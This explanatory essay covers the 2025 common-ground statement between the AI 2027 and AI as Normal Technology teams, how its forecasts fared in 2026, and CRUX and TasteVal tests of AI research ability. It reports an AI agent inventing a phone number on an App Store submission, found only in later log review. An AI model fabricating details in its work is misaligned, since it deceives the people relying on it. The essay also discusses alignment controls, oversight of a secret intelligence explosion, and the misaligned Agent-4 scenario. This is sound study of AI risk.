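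Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then brought the two teams together and drafted a joint statement based on conversations at the workshop, The Curve conference and elsewhere. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor of *AI as Normal Technology* rewrote the draft a few times until all five accepted it as their view. Asterisk published it under their five names on 12 November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

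The joint essay lists eleven points of agreement, and under many of them the teams record what they still dispute. Three points are mainly forecasts for the rest of the decade, two concern what would follow from very advanced AI, and six concern policy. The essay does not offer a middle ground between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor had explained two months earlier, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, why one was hard to find.

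### What they expected by 2029

The five thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, meaning that it would match or beat human experts on all the tasks. These benchmarks include question sets such as Humanity's Last Exam and tests of AI agents such as SWE-Bench and RE-Bench. They thought the system might also saturate the ARC-AGI puzzles, perhaps even the third version.

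The two sides disagreed about what saturating these benchmarks would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks are poor measures of real work, so an AI system could fix the bugs in SWE-Bench better than any human and still be unable to replace a software engineer. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* team agrees that high scores overstate usefulness, but thinks they do so by less. It treats RE-Bench and HCAST, both from METR, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

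The five thought AI would probably still fail regularly at everyday tasks that people find simple. None of them would be very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They had in mind rare but absurd failures. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient flight but won't send the customer to London, whereas an AI agent might get lost on the website, never book anything and then lie about it. They expected AI to be useful where people can easily check its work, but possibly still unfit for settings where mistakes are intolerable. The *AI 2027* team thought developers would plausibly fix these flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected the fixes to take much longer.

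All five also thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world would look basically the same at the start of that year as in 2025. People would still do most jobs, and AI systems would not be able to "independently discover new science".

The remaining forecast is that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, but the teams expect very different things beyond that. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work, while leaving people plenty to do, including controlling AI. The *AI 2027* team expects an internet-sized change to lead very quickly to AI that matters more than any earlier technology.

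### How the definition produces agreement

The five define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, generalise, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans. It can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They call such systems "humans in the cloud".

They first argue that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI takes over a task, the person who did it can probably switch to another. In AI research, automating one part of the process leaves another part as the bottleneck, so research accelerates but not dramatically. Skeptics usually make this argument, but here intelligence explosion proponents also accept it, up to a certain level of AI capability.

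Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with the proponents that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed it in the near future. By definition, it would be at least as good as top humans at adapting, so displaced workers could no longer move to new tasks. Each team accepts what the other thinks would follow from its premise, but they disagree about which premise will come true.

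These two concessions make most of the dispute depend on whether strong AGI arrives. If both teams are nearly sure that the world would be abnormal with strong AGI and normal without it, their forecasts of an abnormal world are essentially their forecasts of strong AGI. If one person thinks strong AGI is 60 per cent likely within the decade and another thinks it is 5 per cent likely, learning whether it arrived would close almost all of the 55-point gap between them. The best crux for the median pair in FRI's 2023 study would have closed their gap by about one point.

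This is a smaller achievement than it looks from the arithmetic, because the crux nearly restates the dispute. AI that did virtually everything better or more cheaply than people could hardly leave the economy unchanged. The question may also stay open until 2035, while nearly all of FRI's questions resolve by 2030.

The definition also doesn't resolve the case the teams most need to settle. An AI system could be better than any human at AI research but worse than top humans at negotiation or running a company. It would not be strong AGI, so it should speed up research only moderately. In *AI 2027*, however, research goes fifty times as fast once Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen partly address this in a footnote, where they write that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if it spends a long time at the level of top humans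 in most jobs but not all. They therefore hold a weaker version of the opening point than the one they signed, and their exception includes the stage at which they expect an intelligence explosion to begin.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider strong AGI a joint property of an AI system and its environment, which no company can create in a laboratory by making language models larger. Developers would need feedback from the real world, which would limit their speed. If AI slowly reached strong AGI like this, the normal-technology framework could remain useful until then, though they think nobody can reasonably foresee or plan for the endpoint. They also commit to a date, which they had rarely done before. If strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade, they accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

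### The medians moved first

The *AI 2027* team's timelines had become longer between April, when the scenario came out, and November.

| Median year for strong AGI | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

Kokotajlo said he changed his forecast because events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. Lifland's changes had more to do with modelling. According to the AI Futures Project, he moved his median to 2033 in July after the team corrected its timelines model and evidence emerged that AI tools were slowing programmers down. He moved it to 2035 in November because of early results from a new model. These shifts were small compared with his earlier ones towards shorter timelines, as his median in 2021 had been 2060.

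At least one shared forecast, that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, depended on this drift. Kokotajlo could not have agreed with it in April, when his median forecast for strong AGI was 2028. By November he could, though the essay describes the *AI 2027* team as agreeing "only barely". Lifland and Larsen could already have agreed in April.

The drift also brought Lifland close to Narayanan and Kapoor on the test they had set for their own view. They would concede defeat if strong AGI arrived by about November 2035. Lifland's median was 2035, so he gave the normal-technology view a roughly even chance of passing that test. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probability, so the size of the disagreement is unknown, but it was probably much smaller than readers of *AI 2027* would guess.

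The drift soon reversed when, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is easier to reach than strong AGI, but the change suggests that the two teams' expectations for the 2020s were unusually close when Carlini collected signatures.

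### Six points on policy

| Shared position | Remaining dispute |
|---|---|
| Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and build other controls too | Whether those controls would still work against superhuman AI |
| Current AI systems should not run critical systems on their own, including nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies and government decisions | The *AI 2027* team might hand over some decisions later, after rigorous proof of safety |
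| Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test AI systems during and after training | None stated |
| Governments need the expertise to track what AI can do and how it spreads | None stated |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None stated |
| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should look out for one | Whether automated AI research would cause an explosion or run into bottlenecks such as a lack of real-world data |

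All five want to fund several kinds of alignment research, including reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble and understanding its internal workings. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think alignment is extremely important for strong AGI because they expect every other control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it helpful but put more weight on the other controls. Their agreement therefore covers the AI systems of the next few years but doesn't extend to the ones the *AI 2027* team fears most.

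Although they are more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor, Kokotajlo and his colleagues leave open the possibility of one day giving it important responsibilities. They expect AI that can handle those responsibilities, so they have to consider when a handover would be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a large part of human work.

The agreement that AI should spread is also consistent with *AI 2027*, in which Agent-4 does its damage inside the company that built it, before the public can use it. Wide use gives people a chance to discover a product's weaknesses and gives defenders the same tools as attackers. The five authors add that they don't mean "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".

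Their agreement about secrecy is the most useful part of the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect an intelligence explosion, but they accept that rapid improvement in secret could be catastrophic, because nobody outside could oversee it or coordinate a response. All five want the public to learn quickly about new capabilities, the rules companies try to instil in their models, methods of control, and safety incidents. They point out that this would be worthwhile even if recursive self-improvement never happened. Someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 2 per cent can still support it as a precaution.

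The points on transparency are also specific enough for a legislature to use. They include protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for independent researchers, who might otherwise break a company's terms of service by testing its models. In 2026, American law still left companies to decide whether to disclose most of what CSET's participants wanted to measure, so the agreement had not yet produced much regulation.

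The essay does not commit the teams to any limits on the speed of AI development. Both teams want the same information, but they may want governments to do very different things with it. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for regulation to "pace the US frontier". Narayanan and Kapoor had asked in a May essay whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, and had urged readers not to skip "the hard work of AI governance".

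### Benchmarks and errands in December 2026

Benchmark progress is ahead of the forecast. GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, more than a year before the earlier of the two forecast dates. The five had singled out this test with the word "even". Progress on it was abrupt. That spring, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter had put the best language model's score at 0.25 per cent in a comment.

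In April, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that AI had saturated many prominent benchmarks within two years and was close to saturating many of their replacements. They listed Humanity's Last Exam among the exceptions at the time. The full forecast, that one system would saturate the whole list, still had a year or two left.

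Both teams predicted the benchmark scores correctly, so saturation has done little to settle their disagreement over what the scores mean. Kapoor and colleagues found that AI agents had improved much more slowly in reliability than in average accuracy. They also noted that software maintainers would reject many of the SWE-Bench solutions that pass the automatic tests. The *AI 2027* team can reply that benchmarks such as RE-Bench were meant to measure progress towards automated research, and that AI has since taken over much of the coding at leading companies.

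The forecast about everyday agents has also held so far, as the OSWorld 2.0 and Epoch AI results show. In an experiment in early 2026, an agent that published an iPhone app gave Apple's reviewers a made-up phone number, a milder version of the lying the five had described.

But this forecast is hard to score. The five thought AI would probably fail regularly at simple tasks, without saying how often it would have to fail for the forecast to be correct. They committed to even less in their concrete example, saying only that they wouldn't be very surprised if an agent couldn't book flights reliably in 2029. If a reliable one appeared in 2027, they could say they had never ruled it out. The example does make clear that an unreliable agent in 2029 would not count against *AI 2027*.

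### A tool that works alone for days

The five authors wrote in their opening point that, before strong AGI, AI would function mostly as a tool and would be unable to operate autonomously for long periods.

The part about autonomy soon proved wrong. In January 2026, two months after the essay, Wilson Lin of the software company Cursor had hundreds of AI agents build a web browser from scratch. They ran nonstop for a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. The browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for the public. In September, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once, for some 88 hours, to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The Next Web reported that the company put the cost in the millions of dollars. The agents proved a result about whether solutions can break down in finite time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes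 its Navier-Stokes proof*, the result was narrower than the company had announced, and OpenAI said it would not claim the Millennium Prize.

Neither team thinks strong AGI has arrived, so the five cannot defend the claim by saying its condition no longer applies. They could answer that these projects were unusually well defined. It is easy to see whether a browser displays a page, and a computer can check a proof.

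The claim that AI works mostly as a tool has held up better. People still choose the goals, and by OpenAI's own figures, its researchers had to step in at least once during most of the longer tasks that agents completed. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which is also compatible with research that accelerates "but not dramatically so", though a few more doublings would not be.

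### AI-written proofs and "new science"

The prediction that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029 has fared worst. In May 2026, six months after the essay appeared, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős (Fortune, 2026).

Much larger results followed in the autumn. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 of them at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the day one of the biggest in the history of mathematics on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*. On 20 November he learned that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used the company's models to prove a general form of the Riemann Hypothesis, news he discusses in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is 17.4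 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. It concerns two quantities that can be calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are nearly identical, except that some terms in the determinant have minus signs. A computer can find the determinant of an *n* × *n* table with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a power of *n*. The conjecture implies that no such method exists for the permanent. Anthropic's result, as Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

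exp(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3))

for some positive constant *c*. Any power *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* log *n*), so the bound overtakes it once (log *n*)^(1/3) exceeds *k*/*c*. This eventually happens however large *k* is. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but also enough.

Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports Anthropic's account that an internal Claude model discovered the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the formal proof, while researchers helped with the presentation. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 张 (2026) quotes Tom Gur of Cambridge as saying that the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. Varun Kanade of Oxford said in the same article that the more famous P versus NP problem would still need new methods.

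The next day, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so the number of steps needed to multiply two large *n* × *n* tables grows roughly as *n*^2.25, compared with *n*^3 for the method taught in school. The difficult part was proving that no algorithm can do better. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson wrote that he had never expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

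Most human scientists work on questions that others posed with money that others provide, so it is a weak objection that people chose these problems and companies paid for the computing power. A better objection is that AI was answering old questions and not asking new ones. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. But this limit may not be firm. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, found that OpenAI's proof introduced a completely new and bizarre code, and that the paper was almost impossible to read without AI help.

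The best defence of the forecast is that mathematics is unusual among the sciences. A mathematician needs no patients, telescopes or chemicals, and a computer can check a proof immediately. On the normal-technology view, this makes mathematics more like chess than medicine. In AI research, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents could do all the engineering for two projects but could not make substantial progress on the research questions.

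However, the five did not define "science" or exclude mathematics, and on any ordinary reading, AI has independently discovered important new mathematics more than two years before the date they gave. The forecast could still prove right about experimental science. They had also written "probably" in the sentence before, so it may be fairer to read the forecast as a judgment of what was more likely than not, though all five still got that judgment wrong.

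### Why both teams could be wrong

When people with opposite biases agree, there is more reason to trust them than if only one had spoken, provided their errors are independent. But the two teams' forecasts may also share an error. A shared error shifts both forecasts by the same amount and doesn't change the difference between them, so the teams can agree perfectly while both are wrong by ten years.

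The teams had an obvious source of shared error, since in November 2025 both were watching the same AI models fail at the same things. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had similarly both underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Kapoor and Larsen's failure to find a near-term disagreement was good evidence that no test over the next few years would easily separate their views, but it was not good evidence of what would happen in those years.

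Writing the essay together probably made the problem worse. Every sentence had to satisfy five people, and the easiest ways to do that were to say that something was possible or to leave a term undefined. After a year of rapid progress, the claims about what might happen still hold, as does the prediction that AI would regularly fail at everyday tasks. But the plain statements that AI would not work alone for long periods or discover new science have held up poorly.

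These errors count more against Narayanan and Kapoor than against Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, so he must have thought it quite likely that AI would make discoveries before 2029. He now has a reason to expect faster progress, as he already did in his forecasts by spring. Narayanan and Kapoor expected strong AGI much later, but they had never predicted that every ability would take decades, and they have always distinguished what AI can do from how quickly society changes.

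The essay was still worth writing, even as a set of forecasts. The teams said in advance that an ordinary-looking 2028 would not refute *AI 2027* and that a saturated benchmark would not refute *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor also named a result that would prove them wrong. The policy points do not depend on the forecasts, since if AI improves faster than everyone expected, governments will have even more reason to find out what AI companies are doing.

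### Reactions and the promised metrics

Readers on Asterisk's site appreciated the essay. One thanked the five authors for "removing ammunition" from people who use disagreement among experts as an excuse to abandon all caution.

Another asked what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each team's mind, and proposed a test for each. The first question was whether Narayanan and Kapoor thought it extremely unlikely that AI could learn to handle complicated travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000. The second was whether the *AI 2027* team would still call AI normal if it did 60 to 70 per cent of the tasks in AI research while people supplied the creative ideas. By Amdahl's law, research would then go at most about 2.5 to 3.3 times as fast, if the percentages measure shares of working time. The second question concerns the gap in the definition between automating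 much of AI research and building strong AGI.

Narayanan has since stated his position in terms close to the essay's. In a July 2026 talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul, reproduced in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026), he said his framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He and Kapoor had said in 2025 that recursive self-improvement was not a crux for them, but it now appeared in the first of his three main arguments. He doesn't seem to expect a discontinuity soon, since the next part of the talk explains why he is "not losing sleep" over it.

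The five ended their essay by promising metrics that would help show which future was coming before it arrived. They wrote that they were already working on these together and told readers to "stay tuned". No joint metrics appear among the AI Futures Project's posts up to October 2026 or the selected essays that Narayanan and Kapoor list up to August. The *AI 2027* team has continued to grade its own scenario and update its model. The closest thing to the promised work is CRUX, a project for testing AI on long, realistic tasks, which Kapoor and Narayanan launched in April 2026 with 15 other researchers. Carlini gave feedback on its first task and Kokotajlo took part in conversations that informed it, but nobody from the *AI 2027* team is a co-author.

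## Tests of AI research ability meant to tell the two views apart

Both teams behind the joint essay expected AI to saturate the main benchmarks, so neither can use high scores as evidence against the other. To tell their views apart, the teams would need to agree in advance on a test for which they predict different results.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much a given test could settle. A result multiplies the odds between two views by

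P(result | first view) / P(result | second view)

If both sides think saturation by 2028 is 90 per cent likely, the factor is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and saturation would not change the odds between the two views. Suppose instead that explosion proponents give a 60 per cent chance that an AI agent will write a publishable AI research paper by the end of 2027, and skeptics give 20 per cent. Success would triple the odds that the proponents are right (0.6/0.2), and failure would halve them (0.4/0.8). Both sides have to write these numbers down in advance, because otherwise each could claim afterwards that it had expected the result.

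### What is wrong with benchmarks

In April 2026, Kapoor and colleagues gave further reasons to distrust benchmarks. Benchmark tasks need a precise description and a result that a computer can check. Developers can train models on such tasks, and some platforms that host benchmarks are also used for training, so a high score may reflect practice on similar problems. Benchmarks can also make AI look worse than it is. An agent may fail because a website requires proof that the user is human. Nobody can afford to run a $20,000 project hundreds of times to get an average, either.

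Explosion proponents complain instead that most benchmarks test engineering. The CSET workshop's organisers knew of no benchmark for research strategy, a gap that the two teams' promised metrics might have filled. Others have since tried to fill it, with results that seem contradictory at first.

### CRUX and the iPhone app

One attempt is CRUX, or Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations, which Kapoor and Narayanan launched that April. Its 17 founding members come from universities, government, non-profits and industry. They include Helen Toner of CSET, two researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute and Shoshannah Tekofsky of the AI Digest. No author of *AI 2027* is a member, though Kokotajlo, Ryan Greenblatt and Ajeya Cotra took part in early conversations about the project.

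CRUX gives an agent one long real-world task that could take a person days or weeks. Researchers help when something incidental, such as a security check, blocks the agent, and they record each time they do. Afterwards they read the logs of its actions in detail. They want to find the best AI can do, not its average performance, so that institutions get some warning before an ability becomes cheap and common. The method is poor at comparing models because the same model might do much better or worse on a second attempt.

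For the first test, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Kapoor and colleagues were less interested in the programming than in the other steps, such as publishing a privacy policy and filling in Apple's forms. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. Building and submitting the app cost about $25, but the whole run cost about $1,000, mostly because the agent kept checking whether Apple had replied.

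The agent made two errors. It couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it, and a person had to help. It also invented the phone number on the submission, which Apple did not catch and the researchers noticed only when they later reviewed the logs. They attribute their four other interventions to Apple's requirements and flaws in their own setup. The finished app works well, apart from a sound switch that does nothing.

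This is a useful warning about automated spam, and CRUX told Apple about it four weeks before publishing. But it hardly helps distinguish the two views, since both are consistent with an agent being able to publish a simple app in 2026. Kapoor and colleagues had seen a related problem with two earlier projects, Cursor's web browser and a C compiler that Nicholas Carlini had Claude write. People disagreed sharply about how impressive these were. Some took them as tests of whether agents can work productively for a long time, and others as tests of whether the resulting software was good.

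### Two unpublished papers

CRUX turned to AI research in July 2026. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. Each paper's authors then graded the agent's work. In this method, which Kirgis and colleagues call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

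Companies had previously tested AI-written papers by sending them to conferences for anonymous review. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted. Conference reviewing is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

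One of the two questions was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm that warns users when a model for analysing tables of data has become less accurate, before anyone knows the right answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The agents could also send their work to AI reviewers. They had five days, which the researchers extended to six after both agents had submitted drafts.

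Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators gave a median 30 per cent chance that the authors would rate an agent's paper at least a weak accept, with answers ranging from 10 per cent or less to 95 per cent. Most also expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one bug for them.

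The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the one on personality a 2 and the one on the alarm a 1 on a six-point scale. David Africa, who reviewed the first, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had concluded that no signal could work after a few had failed. The agents did produce some minor findings that interested the authors, and their first ideas were similar to the authors' own. The agents struggled mainly after those ideas ran into problems.

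| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement about what makes research publishable | Both agents relied heavily on small, hand-picked or artificial data |
| Uncreative responses to problems | AI reviewers found many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims |
| No return to the beginning | One agent dropped six approaches in 14 hours and never tried a new one, though it had more than 100 hours left |
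| Poor sense of time and money | One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five; both spent less than half of their model budget |
| Forgotten instructions | Both papers ran over the nine-page limit |

To check whether the software around the model had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own program for running agents. They saw most of the same failures. This agent also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and keeping only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It improved on the Claude agent by using data that had changed in the real world, whereas the Claude agent had mostly altered data artificially.

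The AI reviewers may matter more than the papers. If AI can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts to train better AI researchers, and open-ended research would become more like mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The agents' own review process never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It was right about these two papers, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right too. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

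### Bias and disagreement

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for thinking that imminent recursive self-improvement leading to runaway superintelligence is unlikely. They accept that this could have affected their choice of papers, how they set up the agents and what they noticed in the logs. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Stephan Rabanser, who co-wrote the original alarm paper, is also on CRUX's core team.

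Bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. AI reviewers had found many of the same faults, and NeurIPS would have rejected both papers for their length alone. Bias could matter more in the choice of questions. A different team might have picked research that needed less originality and argued that such research contributes more to AI progress.

The co-authors also disagree about why the agents failed. The core team blames a lack of creativity and judgement, while others blame faulty reasoning or say the agents got stuck on an early belief. Kirgis and colleagues report this disagreement without settling it. It matters for forecasts because developers may find it easier to train an agent to start again than to make it more original.

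In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), a summary for their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan write that they would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team of future evaluations. This would do more than disclosure, because an intelligence explosion proponent on the team could object to a question or a piece of software before the run and put a probability on the outcome. The twelve forecasters in this study had varied expectations, but none came from the *AI 2027* team.

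### TasteVal

Three months later, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave explosion proponents some of their best evidence so far. It measured part of research taste, the skill whose absence holds back AI research in *AI 2027* until Agent-4 acquires it. According to a passage quoted in *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025), the *AI 2027* team thought better taste mattered because extra researchers would otherwise soon run short of hardware and have to wait for results.

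TasteVal tests taste separately from programming. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, but a second AI agent writes all the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent and could not use AI to design experiments. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks. Every attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one H100, a chip common in AI research. In a sample task that was not part of the test, the researcher has to select text in nine languages from unfiltered web pages to train a small language model. The goal is for the model to predict good writing as accurately as possible.

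The main measure is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) compared with the best human attempt on each task. The model refused one task, but its multiplier barely changes if the experts are compared on only the seven it attempted. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

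These results are directly relevant to the objection that AI researchers would run out of computing power. With the elasticity of 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett used, an unlimited number of AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips could do only about five times as much research. That limit rises in proportion to how much researchers get out of the chips. If AI made every experiment 2.3 times as productive, the limit would be about 11.6, and it would double each time research taste doubled.

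According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. A year at the new pace would make the models 16 times as efficient, with a confidence interval from about 5 to more than 100 times. Jaffe and Sherburn put the trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and used Kokotajlo's assumptions for the rest. This raised from 51 to 88 per cent the chance that improving taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

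They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the unmeasured parts of taste, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve equally fast. They also put their trend into an economic model of recursive self-improvement. If AI ran the whole laboratory, progress became self-sustaining under most plausible assumptions. The model also showed the kind of bottleneck that skeptics expect. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, progress became self-sustaining only under the more favourable assumptions, and never once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending.

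In the same paper, the quality of the models' final answers, ignoring how long they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. The two trends are compatible because scores may rise slowly late in a run. A slightly better researcher would then reach the expert's final score much sooner without ending far above it.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having an AI model classify 540 of the solutions. It found none with a major component that was new to the literature, but none of the human experts' solutions had one either. Either the tasks did not call for invention or 40 hours was too short for it, so the finding gives skeptics little evidence that AI is less inventive than people.

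### The same model in both tests

| | Shadow evaluations | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer an open research question and write a paper | Get the best score on a fixed problem |
| Number of tasks | 2 | 8 |
| Feedback along the way | AI reviewers of unknown accuracy | A reliable score for each solution |
| Judge | Authors of the original papers | A computer, using hidden data |
| Human standard | A paper good enough for a leading conference | The best of at least two experts |
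| Models | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 models, up to Claude Opus 5.5 |

AI improved between the summer and the autumn, but that can't fully explain why the results differ, because Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Claude Opus 4.8, the model that wrote both rejected papers. Its multiplier was 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78. This means it was about as efficient as the best expert on TasteVal's tasks, even though it could not produce a paper that came close to acceptance in the shadow evaluations.

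The separate coding agent does not seem to explain the difference either. When Opus 4.8 did its own programming, its multiplier was 0.80, practically the same.

Having a reliable score probably explains some of the models' performance. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, so that models had to work out what counted as progress, and the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had also been able to use the score, which put the models at a disadvantage in the comparison. Even without the score, the models were working on problems that someone else had chosen and that had a correct measure of success, whereas researchers writing a paper have to persuade readers that they measured the right thing.

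Both tests also showed that models can be good at proposing experiments but poor at judging how much a result proves. In TasteVal, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated an experiment, and ignored later improvements smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The agents in the shadow evaluations dropped promising ideas after tests that were too small to show whether the ideas worked.

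Several other tests from 2026 fit the same division between working on a given problem and deciding what is worth doing:

- In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people who had Fable 5 to help them speed up a training program needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. The pilot assigned the models at random, which makes it a fairer comparison than most, but the task had a clear measure of success.
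- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall is also a member of CRUX.
- Anthropic built a test of the second skill from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, in which a model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with those choices only an estimated 77 per cent of the time, so even a good judge of research would not get full marks.

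### Why both camps can keep their favourite

Explosion proponents can cite TasteVal because it measures a skill their argument depends on and shows that skill improving quickly. They could also point out that companies have since surpassed the models used in the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to repeat the evaluations with newer models and more papers.

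Skeptics can cite the shadow evaluations because these resemble a researcher's work more closely than the other test does. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI can speed up narrow research with a clear measure of success, such as making existing systems more efficient, but they don't think this will lead to explosive progress. The meaning of both results depends on how much of the progress at leading companies comes from improving a known score and how much from open-ended research, which neither test measures. If most of it comes from improving known scores, an agent that can't write a NeurIPS paper might still set off an intelligence explosion.

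Neither result would settle the dispute. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI systems acquire research taste late, so a failure in mid-2026 is not very surprising on that view. Kapoor and Narayanan say that even if agents learn to do open-ended research, other bottlenecks may remain, including a shortage of computing power, the need for real-world data and obstacles that nobody has noticed yet. If an agent passed a shadow evaluation next year, that would remove one bottleneck but would not refute their position.

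A repeat of the shadow evaluations with Opus 5.5 could still be a better test than either study so far. It would need questions that both camps consider important to AI progress, and both camps would have to give their probabilities before the run. It would also help to know how each side expects the speed of AI research to change in the year after an agent succeeds, since their predictions differ most on that point.

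### Narayanan's keynote

In his July 2026 keynote in Seoul, Narayanan said he would keep using the normal-technology framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. In the text published in *AI as Normal Technology*, he takes that possibility seriously but argues that no milestone inside a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Narayanan spoke about what AI researchers should do as AI takes over more of their work, a problem he noted had reached them before lawyers or journalists. People who expect AI to replace them within a few years may decide to make as much money as they can first. Narayanan thinks AI will mostly amplify what people can do, so he advised his audience to build skills that complement it, including agency, taste and judgement. He hopes for a future of human and AI "co-superintelligence".

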